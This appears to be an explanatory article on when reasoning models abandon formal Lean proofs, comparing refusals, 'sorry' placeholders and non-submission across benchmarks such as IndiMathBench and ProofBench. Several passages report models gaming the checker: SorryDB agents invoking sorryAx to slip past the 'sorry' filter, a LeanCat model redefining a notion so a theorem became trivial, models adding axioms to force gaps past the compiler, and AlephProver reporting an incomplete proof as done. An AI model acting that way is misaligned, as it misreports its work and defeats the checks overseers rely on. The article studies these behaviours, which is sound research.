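# When reasoning models give up on a formal proof, and how this differs from informal problem solving

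## Formal proofs, informal proofs and the ways an attempt can end

Language models attempt both formal and informal mathematical proofs. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. An informal proof is written in ordinary prose and symbols, and a person or another AI model has to read and judge it. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, gives OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The working uses tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and most tests limit how many a model may use.

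When a reasoning model cannot find a formal proof, it sometimes stops and either says that it has no proof or returns a file with the hard part left blank. On informal problems, models have more often submitted a wrong solution with full confidence. A test can produce a result that looks like giving up when the model did not give up, so this difference alone does not show that models know when they have failed.

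### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. The user states a theorem and then writes tactics, which are short commands that transform the current goal, such as rewriting it with a known equation or starting an induction. Lean expands the script into a fully detailed proof, and a core program called the kernel checks that proof against the rules of the logic. Jiang and colleagues explain that tactics can contain bugs without doing harm, because a proof is accepted only if it passes the kernel's check.

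Hardly anyone writes a Lean proof from bare logic. Mathlib, Lean's main library, supplies definitions and proved results that a new proof can cite by name, but the names must be exact and the library has gaps. In *Lean-GAP* (2026), models translated graduate algebra exercises into Lean, and every model resorted to guessing names where Mathlib lacked the relevant definitions. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 category-theory problems, includes several hard ones for which the library had no ready lemmas, so human experts had to devise their own. An attempt in Lean can therefore fail for lack of a library result as well as for lack of an idea.

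Here is a very short theorem without its proof:

```lean
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement stands before `:= by` and the proof goes after it. The word `sorry` is a placeholder. In the description of *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), it instructs the compiler to count something as already proven. With a real proof the theorem looks like this:

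```lean
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, works because both sides compute to the same number.

Both versions compile, though Lean prints a warning for the one that uses `sorry`. Lean fills in the missing proof with an axiom, `sorryAx`, and the kernel accepts axioms without proof. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, warns that `sorryAx` can prove anything. The file would still compile if the statement were changed to `2 = 5`, so when a proof uses `sorry`, compiling shows only that the statement is well-formed. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that come in through other theorems. For an ordinary finished proof, it lists at most three standard axioms.

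`sorry` also has legitimate uses. Mathematicians sketch a long proof, mark the open steps with `sorry`, and come back to them later or leave them to someone else. Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, built a benchmark out of such open steps from 78 public projects. The usual test task is also a theorem ending in `sorry`, with the instruction to replace it, so graders have to check whether the answer still contains it. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, filtered out any answer containing `sorry` or its near-synonym `admit` before running the checker. In *SorryDB*, some of the AI agents got round the check for `sorry` by invoking `sorryAx` directly, and the team had to write a script to remove it.

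### Wrong proofs in Lean and in prose

With those precautions in place, the Lean checker rejects a wrong proof, while a mistake in a prose proof stands until a reader finds it. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, a test on graduate-level problems, point out that even expert reviewers can overlook an omitted case or an appeal to a lemma that does not exist. Lean would name the invented lemma in an error message. A bluff, meaning a wrong or incomplete proof that the model presents as complete, can therefore succeed in prose but would fail in Lean.

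However, the checker establishes only that a proof fits the formal statement. Whether that statement expresses what its author intended is a separate question, as Lean's own manual stresses. *IndiMathBench* (Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Indian olympiad problems in Lean, gives an example. A 2018 problem asks for a proof that if a function f on the natural numbers satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n), and m + n always divides f(m) + f(n), then f(n) is always n to some fixed odd power. The problem intends the natural numbers to start at 1, but Lean's start at 0, and several models used Lean's in their translations. The resulting statement compiles but is false, because the function that sends every number to 0 meets both conditions and is not a power of n. No prover could have proved it, so a prover would have been right to stop.

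Models can also exploit this gap in checking. Xu and colleagues report that on one LeanCat problem, a model redefined a key notion so that the theorem became trivial, and the file compiled without proving the real claim. Klingner and colleagues prevented this by cutting the proof out of the model's answer and attaching it to the original statement.

### Single-turn tests, multi-turn tests and pass@k

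In a single-turn test the model gives one answer and gets no feedback. In a multi-turn test it submits a proof, receives the checker's error messages and tries again, up to some limit. Many multi-turn tests add tools, such as a search engine for Mathlib.

Testers often repeat a single-turn test and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is accepted. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts one of them. Then pass@1 is 1/4. For pass@2, note that four attempts form six possible pairs and that three of those pairs contain the accepted proof, so the figure is 1/2. For pass@4 it is 1. In general, with c accepted proofs among n attempts,

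pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. It takes no account of how the failures looked: swap the three wrong proofs in the example for three refusals and every figure stays the same. Published success rates are for this reason nearly useless for studying when models give up, unless the testers also sorted the failures.

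Letting a model revise a proof using error messages can help more than giving it extra independent attempts. On Letson and colleagues' open steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7.8% with one attempt and 15.4% with 32 independent ones, but 27.1% when it could revise up to 16 times using error messages. Klingner and colleagues found mixed results when they compared 32 independent attempts with 32 successive revisions across 14 models. Revision did better by 7.7 percentage points on average on competition problems, but worse by 1.4 on theorems from a benchmark modelled on library mathematics, where each statement depends on many earlier definitions. They ran each revision sequence only once, so the small loss may be noise.

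A wrong proof also means different things in the two designs. In a single-turn test, a wrong proof offered as finished is a bluff, but on the third turn of ten, submitting a shaky proof may be the easiest way to get an error message.

### The endings

An attempt at a Lean proof can end in at least eight ways. In the table, "choice" means that the model ended its answer itself while it still had room to continue, whatever the reason.

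| Ending | What the grader receives | Choice or outside limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof | Code that passes the checker, with no `sorry` and no forbidden axioms | Choice |
| Rejected proof | Code that fails the checker | Usually choice; a token limit can also cut a proof short |
| Explicit refusal | A statement that the model cannot supply the proof, and no code | Choice |
| `sorry` for the whole goal | The theorem with its placeholder still in place | Choice |
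| Partial proof | An outline with `sorry` at the hard steps | Choice |
| Comments in place of code | Remarks about the proof, with nothing to check | Usually choice |
| Empty output | Nothing | Unclear; often a limit or a technical fault |
| Non-submission | No final proof before turns or tokens run out | Limit, at least on the surface |

Explicit refusal, the two kinds of `sorry` and the comments-only answer all count as abstention, because the model ends without presenting a proof as complete. Explicit refusal is the clearest case, and the best-known examples come from o3 in the tests of Biyani and colleagues. The comments-only answer is less clear. Xu and colleagues describe a model that tried a one-line automatic proof of a category-theory result and, when that failed, wrote only comments where the missing lemma should have been. They call this "lazy failure", but the term also covers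 wild guesses at theorem names, so it is broader than giving up.

A `sorry` deep inside an outline follows more work than a `sorry` for the whole goal. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) uses the term "voluntary give-up" only for a model that leaves `sorry` under the goal without trying a single tactic. A partial proof is more informative because it shows where the model got stuck. In an example from *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, the specialised model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 left three `sorry` placeholders, labelled as the continuity, injectivity and surjectivity of a linear map.

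One theorem from SorryDB produced three of the endings. It concerns random paths that are continuous from the right and have limits from the left, and the task was to show that the squared length of such a path has the same properties. Goedel Prover, a model trained specially for Lean, laid out a sensible chain of intermediate claims but wrote `sorry` in place of a proof for every claim that needed work. Google's Gemini, with a library search tool, cited a lemma that does not exist, and Lean rejected the proof. Gemini without the search tool, but with error messages as feedback, worked from the definition and proved the two properties it requires, and Lean accepted the proof. The `sorry` and the invented lemma therefore did not show that this theorem was beyond what a model could prove.

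Researchers disagree about how to interpret a `sorry`. *FATE* treats it as an admitted gap. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark in applied mathematics, takes a harsher view. The models it tested would build the right objects, outline the proof and then insert a placeholder or a new axiom at the technical part, which the paper interprets as an attempt to force an incomplete proof past the compiler. The milder interpretation seems better for a visible `sorry`, since Lean prints a warning about it and human users write it every day. But it is a bluff when a model adds a new axiom that quietly assumes the hard step and presents the file as finished.

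The output alone does not always show why an attempt ended. An empty answer could mean that the model had nothing to offer, that its reasoning ran past the token limit, or that the connection to the provider failed. Klingner and colleagues put all of these into a single error category together with `sorry` and `admit`, and could separate them only in part. For three of their models, they traced many of the failures to an interface that returned an empty string whenever the model overran its limit. *Lean-GAP*, where the task was to write statements rather than proofs, reports a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 often produced no Lean declaration, apparently because its reasoning had used up the output budget. A log of the tokens spent and the errors returned would settle many of these cases, but without one, an empty answer is poor evidence that the model gave up.

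When a model doesn't submit a proof, it may have reached a limit or given up. In FormalProofBench, a model has 40 turns and passes only if it calls a submission tool with a working proof, so a model that finds a proof but never submits it fails. Ravi and colleagues saw models get stuck repeatedly searching for lemmas that do not exist, which uses up turns without any decision to stop. But a model could also use up its turns deliberately. The instructions inside *h1* (2026), an automated prover, list "burning the turn budget on purpose" as a form of giving up, alongside submitting `sorry` and calling the problem impossible. This suggests that the developers had seen or expected the behaviour, but it is not a measurement of how often it occurs.

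A test's rules also determine how an attempt can end. FormalProofBench forbids `sorry` in the final submission, so a stuck model can only submit something wrong, write a refusal or run out of turns. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model there is no turn or time limit and that it must not stop. A run ends only when a submission passes. A refusal triggers another instruction to continue, so a count of final refusals would reflect the rules rather than the model's behaviour.

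## How o3 declined to prove Indian olympiad problems

The best-known case of a model giving up in Lean is OpenAI's o3, which stopped without a proof in about a quarter of its attempts on IndiMathBench. Biyani and four colleagues at Microsoft built this benchmark in 2025 to measure how well models translate olympiad problems into Lean and how many of the resulting theorems they can prove. They report o3's behavior in an appendix, in two short paragraphs and one example.

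### The problems and their Lean statements

The 312 problems come from two Indian exams for school students, the Regional Mathematical Olympiad and the harder Indian National Mathematical Olympiad. There are 98 problems in geometry, 92 in algebra, 77 in number theory, and 45 in set theory and combinatorics. The syllabus leaves out calculus and linear algebra, so the problems need no university mathematics, but many need a clever construction or a long chain of steps.

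Two annotators with Lean experience produced the formal statements over a month. For each problem, twelve language models, including o3, drafted a statement and could revise it up to six times using Lean's error messages. GPT-5 then ranked the drafts and listed their faults. One annotator chose, merged or edited the drafts, and the other checked the result. Most drafts needed editing, because many compiled but left out important details of the problem.

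This checking makes false theorems unlikely but does not rule them out, and a model would be right to stop on a false one. For most of the 312 theorems, no model in the study found a proof, which would have confirmed that the statement is provable.

About 36% of the problems require finding a value rather than proving a statement. A Lean theorem has to be a statement, so the annotators included the answer in it. For example, one 2017 problem is to find the possible values of α given that all the roots of x³ + αx + 4 − 2·2016ⁿ are integers. The Lean version is to prove that α = −3. The Lean task is easier here in one respect, because the prover is given the answer that someone working in prose must find.

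### One turn and ten turns

In the single-turn test, the model had the usual task of replacing `sorry` with a full proof. Its answer had to explain the proof strategy and then give complete Lean code that "should be ready to compile". The prompt ended by asking for the model's "best single attempt". It set no time limit and gave no instructions for what to do if the model found no proof. To follow the format, a stuck model still had to provide some code, however poor.

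In the multi-turn test, the model had up to ten turns, and the run ended as soon as a proof compiled. After each failure, the model received Lean's error messages, including warnings about `sorry`. The prompt was also much longer, with instructions not to use `sorry`, to verify that every library name exists in the current Mathlib, and to write a proof that would earn full marks in an exam.

Biyani and colleagues ran the single-turn test on five general-purpose models. For the ten-turn test they kept only the leading chat model from each of three series, which excluded GPT-4.1 and o3. They later added two small specialised models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion parameters) and Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion). The table shows how many of the 312 theorems each model proved.

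| Model | Single turn | Ten turns with error messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | no run |
| o3 (medium) | 1 | no run |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 3 | 24 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 7 | 36 |

"Medium" is a setting for how much working o3 does before it answers. In the single-turn test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 all proved the same theorem, a 2015 problem with a short proof from Pitot's theorem, which according to the paper was already in Mathlib. Pitot's theorem concerns quadrilaterals with an inscribed circle, so this seems to contradict the paper's remark that no model solved a geometry problem. The slip is minor, but the figure for o3's stops comes from the same paper, which has no table to check it against.

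GPT-5's score rose from 1 to 36 when it had ten turns instead of one. Error messages probably explain most of the gain, although the prompts also differed, and the paper does not report how many of the 36 proofs GPT-5 found on its first turn. At least 35 of the theorems it proved were ones it had failed to prove in the single-turn test. A single-turn failure on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot prove a theorem. o3 might also have scored higher with more turns, and it might have stopped less often if it had expected error messages and another try.

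Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, proved 7 theorems in a single turn, including at least 6 that o3 did not prove. A model of that size is unlikely to be better than o3 at mathematics, so on those theorems o3 probably lacked skill with Lean rather than mathematical ideas. The results don't show whether o3 gave up on them or submitted proofs that failed.

### A quarter of the attempts

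Biyani and colleagues report that o3 gave up in "roughly 25%" of its attempts. They call these graceful failures because, in their account, o3 recognised that it could not find a satisfactory proof and chose to stop instead of offering a speculative one. They interpret this as "an emergent form of epistemic humility", meaning that the model seems to recognise the limits of its reasoning and act accordingly.

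If the percentage refers to the single-turn test, the only proof test for which the paper reports o3 results, o3 stopped without offering a proof in about 78 of 312 attempts. It succeeded in one. In the other 233 or so, it presumably submitted Lean code that failed, though the paper does not sort these answers, and some may have contained `sorry` or been empty. If most were ordinary rejected proofs, o3 submitted a failed proof about three times as often as it stopped, so any ability it had to recognize its limits usually did not prevent a wrong answer. The stops are also weak evidence of such an ability, because o3 solved only one problem and stopping at random would almost never have lost a correct proof.

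The paper doesn't explain how the team identified the stops, or whether an answer containing `sorry` counted as one. It also gives no comparable figure for the other four models. The 25% figure is therefore decent evidence that o3 declined often, but it hardly shows that o3 declined more often than the other models.

A later version of the paper leaves the passage on o3 and its printed example unchanged. Apart from adding the specialised provers, its main change to the proof results is a lower score for GPT-5 on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a competition for North American undergraduates. The score drops from 42 to 28 out of 660 in the main text, but the appendix still gives 42.

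o3 apparently declined some translation tasks too. In notes on how each model handled translation into Lean, Biyani and colleagues write that o3, here at its high setting, sometimes refused to formalize a problem when uncertain. Their evidence is that some responses stated an inability to find solutions. This is odd, because translating a problem does not require solving it. The translation prompt told models not to derive a proof, and where a problem had a known answer the prompt supplied it.

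Perhaps o3 misread the task and tried to solve the problem first. The note may instead draw on responses from the proof test, since the refusal printed there has exactly this form. The paper gives no example or count that would decide between these explanations. If o3 did refuse to translate, that would lend some support to the idea that Lean itself led to the refusal, because translation requires no mathematical discovery.

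The translation results show that o3 did have trouble with the language. Even with library documentation and up to six rounds of error messages, only 205 of its 312 statements compiled, compared with 235 for GPT-5 and 243 for Claude Opus 4. An automatic test then used a language model to try to prove each translated statement from the human version and the reverse. It confirmed 30 of o3's statements as equivalent. The true number is probably higher, since the language model had to find both proofs and got only one attempt.

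### The equation in the printed refusal

The one refusal that the paper prints concerns a problem from the 2001 national olympiad. The task is to show that

x² + y² + z² = (x − y)(y − z)(z − x)

has infinitely many solutions in integers. In the part of the answer reserved for reasoning, o3 wrote that it was "unable to discover (within the time available)" a suitable infinite family of triples. It concluded that it could not supply a complete Lean proof. In the part reserved for code, it wrote only that there was no code.

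The Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education (HBCSE) in Mumbai runs the Indian olympiads, and the solution in HBCSE's *INMO-2001 Problems and Solutions* takes only a few lines. An equation with three unknowns leaves a lot of room to search, so the solution considers only triples in arithmetic progression, meaning three evenly spaced numbers. Call the middle number y and the common difference n, so that x = y − n and z = y + n. The left side becomes

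(y − n)² + y² + (y + n)² = 3y² + 2n²,

and the right side becomes

(−n)(−n)(2n) = 2n³.

Setting them equal and rearranging gives

3y² = 2(n − 1)n².

For y to be an integer, the right side has to be three times a square. Since n² is already a square, it is enough to make 2(n − 1) three times a square. Taking n = 6k² + 1 does this, because 2(n − 1) is then 12k², or 3(2k)². The equation reduces to y² = 4k²n², so y can be 2kn, and the triple is

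((2k − 1)n, 2kn, (2k + 1)n), with n = 6k² + 1.

The squares add up to n²(12k² + 2) = 2n²(6k² + 1) = 2n³, which matches the right side. For k = 1, the difference is 7 and the triple is (7, 14, 21). The sum of squares is 49 + 196 + 441 = 686, and the product is (−7)(−7)(14) = 686. For k = 2, the triple is (75, 100, 125), and both sides equal 31,250. Every positive whole number k gives a new triple, so there are infinitely many.

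A quicker way to find the family is to scale a triple. Multiplying all three numbers by t multiplies the left side by t² and the right side by t³. For 1, 2, 3, the left side is 14 and the right side is 2. The left side is 7 times as large, so multiplying the triple by 7 makes the two sides equal and gives 7, 14, 21 again. The same method works for any three consecutive integers with an even number in the middle, because the right side is always 2 and the sum of the squares is even, which makes the multiplier an integer.

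Both routes depend on one idea, which is to try evenly spaced numbers. After that, only school algebra remains.

Once the prover has this family, the Lean proof is short. It defines a triple for each natural number k in one line of code, then shows that every triple satisfies the equation. After substituting the formulas, both sides are polynomials in k, and Mathlib's `ring` tactic proves such identities automatically. Next, the proof must show that different values of k give different triples. They do because the gap between the second and third numbers is 6k² + 1, which grows with k. Finally, a general library theorem turns "a different solution for every natural number" into "infinitely many solutions". The exact commands depend on how the formal statement expresses infinity, but no step needs specialised mathematics from the library.

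### Whether Lean caused the refusals

Biyani and colleagues suspect that o3 declined because it had to write formal proofs, not because it lacked mathematical understanding. They base this on a few exploratory trials in which they asked o3 for ordinary prose solutions to the same problems, and it often produced "somewhat correct reasoning and answers". They acknowledge that they did not collect these observations systematically.

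Their own printed example fits this suggestion badly. By its own account, o3 lacked a mathematical idea. It reported that it had not found an infinite family of triples, which a prose proof using the same approach would also need. It did not report that it had a solution it could not express in Lean, or that Mathlib lacked a lemma.

That account might be wrong or incomplete. The printed reasoning seems to be the explanation that the prompt asked for, written as part of the answer, and OpenAI does not release o3's full reasoning. Outsiders cannot see whether o3 tried evenly spaced numbers or how hard it searched. Lean could also have had an indirect effect if o3 spent much of its reasoning on syntax and library names, leaving less for the search. The phrase "within the time available" would fit that explanation, but the prompt never mentioned time, and the paper reports working time only for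 GPT-5, which spent an average of 32 minutes per problem across its ten turns.

The paper does not report two further trials that would have been informative on this one problem. One would ask o3 for a prose proof several times, and the other would give it the family and ask only for the Lean proof. If o3 failed the first and passed the second, Lean would probably not be the cause. The opposite result would support the authors' suspicion.

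The informal trials are weak evidence. "Somewhat correct" is a low standard that a prose argument with a gap can meet, and on problems that ask for a value, a model can give the right answer without being able to prove it. o3 may also have remembered some solutions. The problems are old, and prose solutions to at least some of them are on the web, so o3 may have learned these in training without ever seeing a Lean version. It would then do better in prose for reasons that have little to do with how it reacts to a formal task. The paper describes the benchmark as fresh and uncontaminated, meaning that models are unlikely to have seen it in training, which is plausible for the new Lean statements but less so for the problems. Any memory of solutions evidently did not help o3 with the 2001 equation.

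The suspicion could still be right about many of the other refusals. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved some theorems that o3 did not, which suggests that Lean held o3 back on some problems. *LEAP* (2026), a later study of olympiad problems, concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited by its ability to write valid Lean, not by its mathematics. A breakdown of o3's refusals by topic would help, but the paper doesn't give one. If most of them were on geometry problems, thin library support would be a likely cause, because Mathlib lacks many of the constructions that olympiad geometry uses. If most were on problems that require inventing an example, like the 2001 equation, missing ideas would be more likely. The paper prints only one refusal, which isn't enough to determine what caused the other seventy or so.

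## How often models give up in other Lean tests

In Lean tests other than IndiMathBench, published figures for giving up range from under 1% of a model's failures to more than a quarter, and one agent left most of its problems without any answer. The testers used different models and also counted giving up in different ways. Some counted only a bare `sorry`, some also counted empty answers and failed connections, and others counted runs that ended without a submission.

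### Bare placeholders on computer-generated theorems

*Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* uses the narrowest definition, counting a give-up only when the model leaves `sorry` under the goal and tries no tactic. A program generated its two sets of theorems. In the first set, the model has to prove that a small Turing machine halts, or that it runs forever. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a short table of rules. In the second set, the model has to prove that two long expressions are equal for all 32-bit numbers. The expressions mix arithmetic with operations on single bits, as in x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), where XOR adds the numbers without carrying and the AND term supplies the carries.

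Nine models, including o3, made 16 attempts at each of 200 Turing-machine theorems. Eight models, not including o3, made 16 attempts at each of 240 equation tasks, and hardly any succeeded. The paper counts 181,958 errors in the failed attempts, of which 8,871 (4.88%) are voluntary give-ups. Irrelevant or invented material accounts for 67% of the errors, and misused tactics for 23%.

The published 4.88% is a share of error messages, and one failed proof can produce several. The two sets together contain 59,520 attempts, so there were about three errors per attempt. A bare `sorry` produces only one message. If every give-up produced one message, and the error table covers exactly these attempts, then the models gave up in about 15% of them.

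The 8,871 cases are also less independent than they look. The testers ran the open models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Sixteen attempts at a theorem should then give nearly identical answers, so a single bare `sorry` could be counted as sixteen give-ups.

The paper gives no breakdown by model, so o3's share is unknown. It prints one full example, from Kimina-Prover, a specialised prover with 7 billion parameters. The prompt included a program ending in `sorry` and asked for the entire program back. Kimina-Prover returned it with several definitions altered and the `sorry` still in place. The paper suggests that the model could not work out a proof, or that it had often seen `sorry` in Lean files and took it for an acceptable answer. The model may also have done little more than copy the supplied program with errors, so meeting even this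 strict definition does not guarantee that a model decided to stop.

### Placeholders and empty answers across fourteen models

Klingner and colleagues provide the best comparison between models, because they tested all fourteen with the same prompts on the same problems. They used 50 competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark and 50 library-style theorems from the miniCTX benchmark. With 32 independent attempts and up to 32 revisions per problem, the models produced 56,443 failed answers. The team classed 7,243 of these (12.8%) as "generation" failures, a category that combines `sorry` and `admit` with empty answers and failed calls to the provider.

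The table shows this category for eight of the models, next to proofs that stopped while Lean still had goals open. Both columns are shares of each model's failures.

| Model | "Generation" failures | Proofs ending with open goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.7% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.9% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 21.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 9.0% |
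| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 16.2% |

The figures for Nemotron, Qwen and DeepSeek are weak evidence about giving up, because their interface returned an empty string when they overran the token limit. For Opus 4.7, Klingner and colleagues attribute most generation failures to `sorry` and `admit`, but they give no separate count. The share of its failures that contained a placeholder was therefore below 26.9%, and probably above half of that.

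The percentage of failures that contain `sorry` can mislead when one model fails much more often than another. Suppose two models each leave `sorry` in 5 of 100 attempts, but one fails 20 times and the other 80. The percentage is 25% for the first model and about 6% for the second, although both left `sorry` equally often.

This effect cannot account for the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 made at most 6,400 attempts, counting revisions. Even if all of them had failed, which is far from true, generation failures were only 0.7% of its failures, so it had fewer than 50. Opus, when revising, left 7 of the 50 miniCTX theorems unproved. If the team logged every failed revision, those seven theorems alone account for 224 failures. Generation failures were 26.9% of Opus's failures, so it would have had at least 60, more than GPT-5.4.

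Opus left more placeholders than GPT-5.4, but it was also one of the two strongest models in the test. It proved 86% of the miniCTX theorems when it could revise, the best result on that set. GPT-5.4 ranked just behind the leaders on miniCTX and was about average on the competition problems.

Klingner and colleagues conclude that Opus "tends to admit defeat more readily", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash make an attempt whatever their confidence. But the researchers did not measure confidence, and judging by the table's last column, part of the difference may be in whether the models mark their gaps. A proof that ends with goals still open is as unfinished as one that ends in `sorry`, but the model has not marked the gap. Opus had the lowest share of such proofs among all fourteen models, and GPT-5.4's share was six times as high. Some of GPT-5.4's unmarked gaps may correspond to gaps that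 Opus would have marked. In other cases, GPT-5.4 may have believed that its last tactic had finished the proof.

Models were told to give a full, complete proof and to put only valid Lean in the final block, but neither the first prompt nor the revision prompt forbade the placeholder `sorry`, which is valid Lean. During revision, a model might also leave `sorry` at a hard step so it can settle the outline first and return to the gap on the next turn. The paper doesn't report generation failures separately for independent attempts and revisions, so some of Opus's placeholders could be unfinished work of this kind. Generation failures made up 16.4% of failures on the competition problems and 10.2% on the library-style theorems, although the models mostly did worse on the library-style theorems.

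The two Goedel provers gave nearly identical answers in all 32 independent attempts, probably because the temperature setting, which controls how much answers vary, had not taken effect. So the larger Goedel model's 17.4% may come from a small number of answers, each counted up to 32 times.

### Compiled proofs that still contain `sorry`

Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, came across placeholders while using Lean to choose between candidate answers to competition problems. A model proposed eight different answers to each problem, and their system produced a Lean theorem for each one, stating that the answer was correct. A prover then attempted each theorem once.

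Feng and Shi tested the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model produced proofs that compiled for 15.1% of the theorems, but only 7.3% had a compiled proof without `sorry`. More than half of the compiled proofs were therefore incomplete, and checking only for compile errors would have doubled the model's score. With Kimina-Prover, both rates were 6.5%.

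At most one of eight different answers can be right, so at least seven in eight of these theorems asserted a wrong answer. Unless the translation into Lean had changed the problem, those theorems were false and had no proof, so a prover was right not to complete them. For the same reason, Kimina-Prover's clean record doesn't show greater skill. Feng and Shi don't report whether DeepSeek-Prover-V2 left its placeholders mainly in theorems that asserted wrong answers.

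Their count also misses every `sorry` in a file that failed to compile for some other reason. It would probably also have missed the altered program that Kimina-Prover returned in the Turing-machine test.

### Reports without a rate

Xu and colleagues list "lazy failure" among the five main ways models failed on LeanCat. They identified it by reading failed attempts at the 80 problems they had graded medium or high difficulty, almost none of which general-purpose models could prove without a search tool. They don't say how many attempts they read or how many were lazy failures. Even a count would overstate how often models stopped, because the label is so broad.

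The three labelled placeholders that *FATE* shows from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are also just an example and don't show how often this happens. *FATE* also gave o3 64 attempts at each theorem. o3 proved 51.3% of the textbook exercises, 3 of the 100 graduate-level problems and none of the 100 hardest. The paper describes o3 as the only model that went straight to attempted Lean code, with no prose first. This general description could overlook occasional refusals, but it suggests that o3 didn't decline in words a quarter of the time, even though most of the problems were too hard for it. The prompt or the type of problem may explain the difference from IndiMathBench.

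DeepSeek-R1's missing outputs in *Lean-GAP* are weaker evidence than any of these, since a token limit probably caused them.

### Agents that never submit

Models that work over many turns can fail to deliver a proof without writing `sorry` or a refusal. The clearest evidence comes from *ProofBench* (2026), a public leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. It grew out of the benchmark that Ravi and colleagues published in March 2026. The October version has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, while the March paper had 200, so their scores are not comparable.

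A run goes as follows:

1. The model receives the problem in prose and as a Lean statement. It doesn't receive a prose proof.
2. It then has up to 40 turns. It can search Mathlib with a tool called Loogle, and it can run Lean code, which returns error messages, open goals and warnings about `sorry`. In the March version a model could make six tool calls per turn, and the software dropped any further calls without warning.
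3. A counter shows the model which turn it is on. From ten turns before the end, the software adds warnings of increasing urgency.
4. On the last turn, the submission tool is the only one on offer.
5. The model can submit once. The grader compiles the proof and lists the axioms behind it, and a proof that depends on `sorry`, `admit` or an added axiom scores zero.

The instructions that Ravi and colleagues print strongly encourage models to submit. They state that a model gets no points unless it submits, that it should stop exploring when few turns remain, and that "an imperfect submission beats no submission". The ban on `sorry` applies only to the final proof, so a model can still use it as a placeholder while testing an outline. But a model that reaches the last turn without a proof loses nothing by submitting a broken one.

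Vals AI reports that many models on its leaderboard nevertheless do not submit reliably and use up the 40 turns instead. DeepSeek V4 is the extreme case. It proved 16 of the 100 problems, and nearly all of its submissions were valid proofs, so it must have submitted nothing on roughly 80 problems. Inkling also rarely submitted, and it proved none of the problems.

Vals AI describes both models as "unable to stop working" rather than unable to do mathematics. If that is right, they scored low because they didn't finish, which is almost the opposite of giving up. Consistent with this, DeepSeek V4 used about 627,000 tokens per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5, which proved all 100 problems, used about 262,000.

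But DeepSeek V4's high success rate on submitted proofs doesn't show that it could have proved the other problems. A model can use the code tool to check whether a proof compiles before submitting it, so even a weak model will have nearly all its proofs accepted if it submits only those that passed the check. DeepSeek V4 may have found about 16 proofs, submitted those, and kept searching on problems it couldn't solve. Inkling has no accepted proofs to support the claim that it could do the mathematics.

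Vals AI's description would be supported by a count of runs in which the model had a complete, compiling proof but did not submit it, and Vals AI gives no such count. Without it, a missing submission could mean that the model lost track of the instructions, or that it had only a broken proof and would not present it as finished. The second would be a form of abstention, but both score zero.

Empty answers hardly matter here, though they make Klingner and colleagues' figures very hard to interpret. Only three of about 5,200 runs by 52 language models produced no output. In two of those, the model reached its limit of 128,000 tokens without responding, and Vals AI reran the third.

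At the top of the leaderboard, three Claude models and a specialised system called AlephProver have proved all 100 problems, so there are no cases of giving up to count.

### A proof that needed a larger budget

AlephProver reached 100 only on its second run. The company Logical Intelligence built the system and runs it on its own computers, so Vals AI sent it each theorem with the proof left as `sorry` and checked what it returned. Neither AlephProver nor the language models could search the web, but AlephProver could write separate helper lemmas, while the language models had to fit theirs inside a single proof.

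On the first run, AlephProver could spend up to $75 and 90 minutes on each problem. It reported that it had proved all 100. Vals AI recompiled the proofs, inspected their axioms and found that one was incomplete. AlephProver had spent the full $75 on that problem. Because it still counted the problem as proved, the system as a whole bluffed, even if no model inside it decided to hide the gap.

The problem is an exercise from Robin Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry. It asks for a proof that if a shape is defined by polynomial equations, and one more equation is added that does not already hold everywhere on the shape, every piece of what remains has exactly one dimension fewer, much as a plane cuts a sphere in a circle. The idea is standard, but the Lean proof can require a lot of preparation. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also proved the theorem, after writing about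 450 lines of supporting results on dimension. According to Vals AI's notes, no language model has proved it, but the notes must predate the results of the three Claude models that now score 100%.

Vals AI tried AlephProver on this problem three more times with the same $75 limit, and it failed the same way each time. Logical Intelligence then said the limits were lower than it had intended and asked for a full rerun with up to $500 and 24 hours per problem. In the rerun, AlephProver proved the theorem for $113, compared with an average of $9.35 over all problems.

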